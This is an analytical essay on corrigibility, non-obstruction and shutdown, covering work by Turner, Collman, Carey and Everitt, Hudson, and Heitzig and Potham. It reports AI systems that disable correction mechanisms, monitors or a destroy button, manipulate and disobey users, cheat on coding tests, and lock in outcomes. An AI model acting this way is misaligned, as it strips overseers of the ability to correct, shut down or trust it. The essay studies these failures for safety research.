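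Part of Collman's argument depends on treating the inequality as a rule that the AI follows. The AI in his example locks in the milder 80s utopia because it has to stay non-obstructive and expects people to change their minds. If people use the inequality only to judge an AI, the AI has no such reason to act early.

Collman's objection still applies to Turner's claim that people who think they want corrigibility really want non-obstruction. That claim is wrong, or at least incomplete, if people would prefer an AI that fails the non-obstruction condition to one that passes it. In the 80s example, the lock-in passes and reflection fails, though nearly anyone unsure of their goal would choose reflection. This counts against Turner's claim even if nobody programs the inequality into a machine, because the claim describes what people want.

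In his own post, Turner also treats non-obstruction as a goal, not only a description. He presents corrigibility as a strategy for achieving it and asks whether someone could prove that a given AI is non-obstructive. Anyone who aims for non-obstruction, or tries to prove that an AI has it, needs to know whether it is the right property.

### The 98% margin

After talking to Turner, Collman added a note to his post reporting that they agreed there was a problem. Turner suggested that a small margin would clear up the likely cases, and Collman accepted this. The revised condition is roughly

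$$\forall P \in S:\quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \;\geq\; 0.98\, V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI}).$$

Turner's original definition already allowed a small loss, but only to avoid trivial counterexamples. The revised version allows one so that people can give up a little of one goal for the sake of others. Collman gave the example of spending a few thousand years on reflection, which he thought might reduce attainable utility by quite a bit, but by less than 2%.

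He wanted a function that gives the margin needed for any set S, but didn't see how to construct one. He didn't mind whether the margin was 0.01% or 0.001%, but he thought something strange would be going on if it was 80%.

Neither Turner nor Collman published tests of the 98% rule, so the tests below, including all their numbers, are not theirs. The first adds two more plans to the 80s example.

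| | 80s hairstyles | Scientific discovery | Wild nature | Strict condition | 98% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 100 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Lock-in | 100 | 30 | 30 | passes | passes |
| Reflection | 99 | 90 | 90 | fails | passes |
| Slower reflection | 95 | 90 | 90 | fails | fails |
| Small loss everywhere | 98 | 9.8 | 9.8 | fails | passes |

The margin allows reflection and lets the AI tell people about the better plan in the case of P and Q. But slower reflection fails because it takes 5 points from the 80s goal, even though it adds 80 points to each of the others. Collman's objection to demanding Pareto improvements therefore still applies once the sacrifice exceeds 2%. The lock-in still passes, since relaxing a condition can't exclude anything that met it before. An AI may still prevent reflection, though it no longer has to. The last plan passes too, although it makes everyone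 slightly worse off.

Collman's function would have to measure the largest share of any one goal that people would have to give up under the plan they'd choose while unsure what they want. In the table, this share is 1% for reflection and 5% for slower reflection. Calculating it for a real set of goals would require knowing how tall the spikes are, which is what Turner and Collman disagreed about.

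Percentages are also a problem because they depend on where a payoff function puts zero. A goal that falls from 100 to 90 keeps 90% of its value and fails. Adding 1,000 to every payoff leaves the ranking of all outcomes and gambles unchanged, but the score now falls from 1,100 to 1,090, which is about 99.1%, so the goal passes. If the scores are negative, even an AI that changes nothing fails, because when people would get −100 without the AI, the rule requires at least −98 with it.

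One could instead set a limit in points, such as a loss of no more than 2. Adding 1,000 to every payoff then makes no difference, but multiplying them all by ten does. Or one could score every goal from 0 for its worst outcome to 100 for its best. This avoids both problems, provided people can agree on the worst and best outcomes. If the best outcome for some goal is a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies, losing everything on Earth might lower that goal's score by much less than 2%.

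Small losses may also add up. If each of a series of AI systems preserves 98% of what people could achieve before it, 82% remains after ten systems and less than half after 35. Turner's advert maximisers could all satisfy the 98% rule if each is compared with the world just before people turned it on, rather than with the world at a fixed date. For a single AI with a fixed policy, a comparison on the first day that covers its whole future limits the total loss from all its later actions to 2%. But if people renew the comparison every year, each year's loss becomes part of the next year's baseline, and the losses can build up again.

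Turner's suggested period of about a year doesn't fit Collman's example of reflection either. A few thousand years of thinking may sacrifice very little value if the future is long enough. Christiano makes a related point about settling space, where astronomical events take millions of millennia and human decisions change the timing only by decades. If a goal gained value at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 3,000 years would lose 0.0003% of that value. But people who spend a whole year reflecting may achieve none of what they otherwise could have that year. The same is true over any period for a goal with a deadline, such as living to see the 80s utopia oneself.

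A short period makes the baseline flatter, because people have less time to build something that transforms the world by mistake. But it also misses harm that takes longer to appear. An AI could pass by helping with every goal in S for its first year while making itself impossible to remove. Extending the comparison to a century would reveal that harm, but it would also give people without the AI time to make the mistakes Collman describes, and the baseline would then include those mistakes.

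## What later formal work shows

Carey and Everitt report that Michael Dennis, commenting on Turner's 2020 post, suggested that corrigibility might be the *only* way to be non-obstructive, and in 2023 they proved a version of this claim. They cite Turner's post but don't cite Collman's reply or discuss his examples. Applying their definitions to his examples, however, gives different results from applying Turner's.

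### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt reduce the question of control to a single decision about shutting down. Five things happen in order:

1. The AI takes a first action, which may influence the human.
2. The human makes a request, H, based on whatever they know. H = 0 means "shut down".
3. The AI takes a second action, such as obeying or ignoring the request.
4. The AI and any agents it has created either shut down (S = 0) or keep running.
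5. The human receives some utility, U.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate because an AI may try to obey and fail, for instance if it has already created other agents that won't stop. A longer interaction is a series of these problems, one for each moment when the AI could shut down.

An AI is *obedient* if

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

Here π is the AI's policy, and "do" means setting the request to "shut down" regardless of what the human would have asked. An AI therefore counts as disobedient if it would ignore a shutdown request, even if it never receives one.

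A human is *vigilant* if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \;\Longrightarrow\; H=0.$$

Here pa^H is the information the human has when making the request, and U_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the AI shut down. So a vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it would give them higher expected utility. That expectation depends on the AI's actual policy, not on what the human believes about it, so a human whom the AI has lulled into trusting it may not be vigilant. Vigilance allows unnecessary requests, so a human who always asks for shutdown is always vigilant.

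Finally, an AI is *cautious* if shutting it down does no harm on average (E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where zero is neutral utility). Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. They prove that the human's expected utility is at least zero with such an AI.

### When non-obstruction requires obedience

To define non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt first say that a policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

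$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

They then imagine changing the human's utility function and, with it, the human's behaviour. For example, someone who stops enjoying a chatbot may start asking it to shut down. The new utility function and behaviour correspond to P and pol(P) in Turner's inequality. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them.

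Carey and Everitt exclude changes that would make the human careless and consider only *vigilance-preserving* changes, under which the human stays vigilant in any circumstances where they were vigilant before. They prove (Theorem 14) that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

The proof from left to right starts with a vigilance-preserving change, after which the human is still vigilant. The AI is still obedient, because obedience depends on how it responds to a request, not on why the human made it. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human requests shutdown and the AI complies, so the human gets the shutdown outcome. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. On average, the human therefore does no worse than under shutdown.

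For the converse, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the two properties and construct a human whom it obstructs. If the human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they should, Carey and Everitt keep the human's behaviour the same but subtract a large penalty from the human's utility whenever the AI keeps running in one of those situations. Shutting down never incurs the penalty, so a large enough penalty makes the policy worse than shutdown. If the AI might ignore a request, they change the human to one who makes the request in a situation where this could happen, and who loses so much utility from being ignored that shutdown would again be better.

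The theorem supports Turner's view that non-obstruction explains much of the appeal of corrigibility. It can also be reconciled with his claim that an AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible, because the theorem and the claim cover different goals. His example was an AI that makes people much more capable but doesn't let them modify it. Turner's set S might contain only goals about how the world turns out. The theorem also covers a human who minds being disobeyed more than anything else, and an AI that refuses to stop obstructs that human however much it helps in other ways. Dennis's conjecture is therefore true for a very wide set of goals but may be false for a narrower one. Carey and Everitt say they have "partly" confirmed it.

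Obedience and vigilance also cover less than Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, because they don't rule out manipulation that leaves the human with no reason to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human doesn't have to stop it, since the cure outweighs the manipulation.

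### A chatbot that does the opposite of what it is told

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike talking to it. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who enjoys it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they dislike talking to it, but if it manipulates them, they ask it to stop exactly when they enjoy it.

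A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them scores 1/2 on average. A chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they say gets the same score, because disobeying them reverses the effect of the manipulation. Carey and Everitt call this second chatbot *shutdown aligned* because it stops whenever stopping is better for the user.

Now suppose that the user no longer cares about the conversation and just wants to be obeyed. Carey and Everitt report that the manipulative chatbot scores −1, against 0 for shutting down. They don't list the payoffs, but 1 for being obeyed and −1 for being disobeyed give the same scores:

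| | User enjoys talking | User dislikes talking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request after manipulation | stop | continue | |
| What the chatbot does | continues | stops | |
| Original payoff | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Payoff if the user wants to be obeyed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Same user, if the chatbot always shuts down | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The chatbot is therefore obstructive, even though it served the original user perfectly. The example shows that obedience has a benefit beyond getting the right result, because it still protects people if their values turn out to differ from the ones the AI has inferred. This protection was Turner's original reason for wanting corrigible AI.

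### What happens to Collman's examples

Turner compares an AI with the same AI never switched on, while Carey and Everitt compare it with the same AI shut down after its first action. The effects of that action therefore appear on both sides of the inequality. This difference matters a great deal when their definition is applied to Collman's examples, which Carey and Everitt do not do themselves.

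In the example with goals P and Q, Turner's strict inequality forbids the AI to mention the better plan because doing so would leave people who want Q one point worse off. Carey and Everitt's definition allows the AI to mention the plan as its first action. If the AI then shut down, people would still know about the plan and follow it, so those who want Q get 99 whether or not it shuts down. The AI therefore obstructs nobody and has no reason to hide what it knows. Collman's abandoned repair had the same aim, but the baseline here includes only what the AI has told people, not everything it knows.

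But the same feature also permits damage. If the AI's first action permanently locks in the 80s utopia, shutting down afterwards changes nothing, so the AI does exactly as well as shutdown. This holds even if the lock-in leaves all three goals at 5. That outcome violates Turner's inequality, since people would have had 100, 10 and 10 without the AI. And if each later moment is a new shutdown problem, the baseline includes everything the AI has done so far, much as it did in Turner's example of the advert maximisers.

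Caution is meant to close part of this gap, but Theorem 14 doesn't require it. Without caution, an AI can make itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over an electricity network so thoroughly that people would end up at −50 if they switched it off and −20 if they left it on, compared with 0 if they had never built it. (These numbers are invented.) A vigilant human leaves it on, so people end up worse off even though the AI is obedient and non-obstructive. Caution rules this out because shutdown would leave people below 0.

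How much caution protects people depends on what level of utility counts as zero. Carey and Everitt let zero represent whatever level people require. If it represents what people would have had without the AI, Collman's problem returns. An AI that persuades people to reflect before choosing the 80s utopia leaves those who really wanted it at 99 instead of the 100 they would have had without the AI. That puts them one point below zero, so the AI isn't cautious towards them. If zero is set lower, persuading people to reflect counts as cautious, but so may doing them a good deal of harm.

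The assumption of vigilance also sets aside Collman's worry about people who want one thing and behave as if they wanted another. For example, a chatbot user might come to dislike talking to it but carry on out of habit. Because their values have changed without changing their behaviour, the change may not preserve vigilance, in which case the theorem gives them no guarantee. This comes close to one side of Collman's dilemma about pol, in which a guarantee for competent people fails everyone else. The problem is milder here because people need to be competent only at asking the AI to stop. The AI must also ensure that they are vigilant in the actual situation, rather than assume it.

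Perfect vigilance doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. If people would rush into the 80s utopia whether or not the AI was running, shutting it down wouldn't help, so a vigilant human has no reason to ask for a shutdown. An AI that silently watches this happen still counts as non-obstructive. The theorem doesn't address Collman's complaint that people want more from an AI than this.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It also has a practical problem, because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and engineers who had that function could simply tell the AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human.

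### Counting the ways people can change an AI

The formal measure that Turner had been preparing in 2020 appeared the following year in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. It concerns how far people can change an AI's policy, and it involves neither goals nor a comparison with the AI being off. For a time n later than t, Turner's measure is, in shortened notation,

$$\max_{p}\; I\big(\pi^{H}_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t,\, \pi^{AI}_t\big).$$

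Here π^H and π^AI are the policies of the human and the AI, and s_t is the state of the world at time t. The symbol I is mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the AI's later policy by knowing the human's policy now. The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the policies a human could think of. The measure is 3 bits if people can reliably install any one of eight policies, and 0 if the AI disables its controls or steers people to the same new policy whatever they try.

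In Turner's toy example, a human and an AI choose whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can reprogram the AI through a terminal. Disabling the terminal or forcing a colour lowers the AI's score, but persuasion doesn't, since the human could have decided to ignore it. Turner's measure depends on what people *could* do, rather than on what they *would* do, as non-obstruction does. The mistakes people tend to make therefore don't affect it, and there are no default spikes for the AI to preserve.

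Turner's measure can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. He points out that an AI would still score highly if it killed someone just before changing its policy as that person asked. One commenter imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the good ones scores about 100 bits and a free choice among the bad ones about 166, so by this measure people would have more control over an AI that offered them only bad options. The commenter thought non-obstruction "does much better at capturing what we care about". Turner offered the measure as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution, and warned that it would be unsafe to have a smart AI optimise it.

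### Why a maximiser resists correction

Turner's post builds on an environment he had analysed earlier in 2021. An agent can move between three places, A, B and C, and receives a reward based on where it is after ten steps. People give it a policy that takes it to A unless it immediately disables its correction mechanism, in which case it can go to any of the three.

If the reward depends only on the final place, allowing correction gets the agent the reward for A, while disabling it lets the agent get the highest of the three rewards. Allowing correction is therefore optimal only if no other place is better than A, which holds for at most a third of the ways to assign three different rewards. Even then, the agent does just as well by disabling correction and walking to A.

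People would like an agent that accepts correction towards place A, B or C, depending on what they decide. For accepting to be optimal in every case, each place must be at least as good as the other two, so all three rewards must be equal. But then every policy is optimal and the agent has no reason to do anything. A higher reward for reaching a place through correction would make the agent accept correction, but if people weren't planning to correct it, it would have a reason to manipulate them into doing so. Soares and colleagues had found the same difficulty with the shutdown button.

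Turner called this kind of corrigibility incoherent in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their theorem says that anyone with consistent preferences over gambles acts as if maximising expected utility. No single ranking of final outcomes makes the agent accept every correction, pursue a goal, and leave people's decisions alone. This helps explain why Collman's proposal to maximise a total over S looked nothing like corrigibility.

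The result depends on the reward being fixed and attached to outcomes. Turner noted that an earlier method of his, attainable utility preservation, sometimes avoids the problem. It penalises an agent for changing its *own* ability to achieve various goals, compared with doing nothing. If people would shut the agent down when it does nothing, preventing the shutdown changes that ability a lot, so the penalty is large. The comparison with doing nothing therefore makes the penalty depend on what people intend to do. Turner didn't regard the method as a solution because it works only in a narrow range of situations.

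Turner later added a warning that the analysis treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he had come to consider a serious misconception. In his later view, reward in training works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system, and a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal. The argument about ideal maximisers is still valid, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

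### Accepting updates to any goal

A more recent proposal, Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), drops the requirement that the reward depend only on outcomes. It converts almost any goal into a version that leads the AI to accept changes sent through designated channels. The AI can refuse updates without penalty, and its reward for each action is the value that action would have for the original goal if the AI refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The AI considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future pursuit of the goal.

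Hudson illustrates this with an AI that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices look like this:

| | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal, direct route | 10 | 6 |
| Original goal, button first | 9 | 9 |
| Transformed goal, direct route | 10 | 10.1 |
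| Transformed goal, button first | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours going directly and refusing. If designers forbid refusal, it favours the detour. The transformed goal favours going directly and accepting.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal of passing the tests and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases with the transformed goal.

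In this construction, the baseline is the AI's original goal with updates refused, and the human isn't modeled, so it avoids both Collman's spikes and the problem of pol. But it doesn't help people who don't know they are making a mistake. Hudson says it meets only the first of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, obedience. The other two, keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless, would have to come from the original goal.

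### Maximising human power

Collman's discarded total has a close relative in recent work. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that an AI should increase people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals without pushing the measure to its maximum. Potham had also worked with Harms on corrigibility as a requirement in its own right. Here, the hope is that it will emerge from the pursuit of human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a measure of one person's power from a list of axioms:

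$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

C is the probability that person h achieves goal g from state s, discounted for delay. The suggested value, ζ = 2, means squaring the probabilities before adding them up. If a person can choose with certainty among k separate goals, their power is log₂ k bits.

The measure does not compare outcomes with those when the AI is off. Heitzig and Potham say one could require the measure to stay at or above its starting level, which would resemble Turner's fixed baseline, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy. If the scores in the 80s example are percentage chances, the sum of squares is 1.02 with the AI off, 1.18 for the lock-in and 2.60 for reflection. The measure therefore favours reflection, as Collman's total does.

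Heitzig and Potham's measure of power treats spikes differently. One axiom requires power to rise when some probability of success moves from a harder goal to an easier one. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of achieving one goal and a 20% chance of achieving another. Changing these to 90% and 10% leaves their sum the same but raises the sum of their squares from 0.68 to 0.82. Heitzig and Potham want this because a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. But if someone is unsure which goal is theirs, the AI may also make a spike taller at the expense of the goals around it. The measure strongly penalizes inequality between people, but not between one person's possible goals.

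The AI needs a model of how people act given each goal, which Turner calls pol. Turner thought nobody could work it out. Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI has such a model and allow the model to include people's mistakes, which can make the AI more careful. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the AI asks for confirmation once before obeying. But the AI may give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them coordinate.

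The AI also does not always let people turn it off. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. For most settings of their model, the AI leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the button too often or to lose too much while the AI is paused. It disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently remove the help it gives with everything else.
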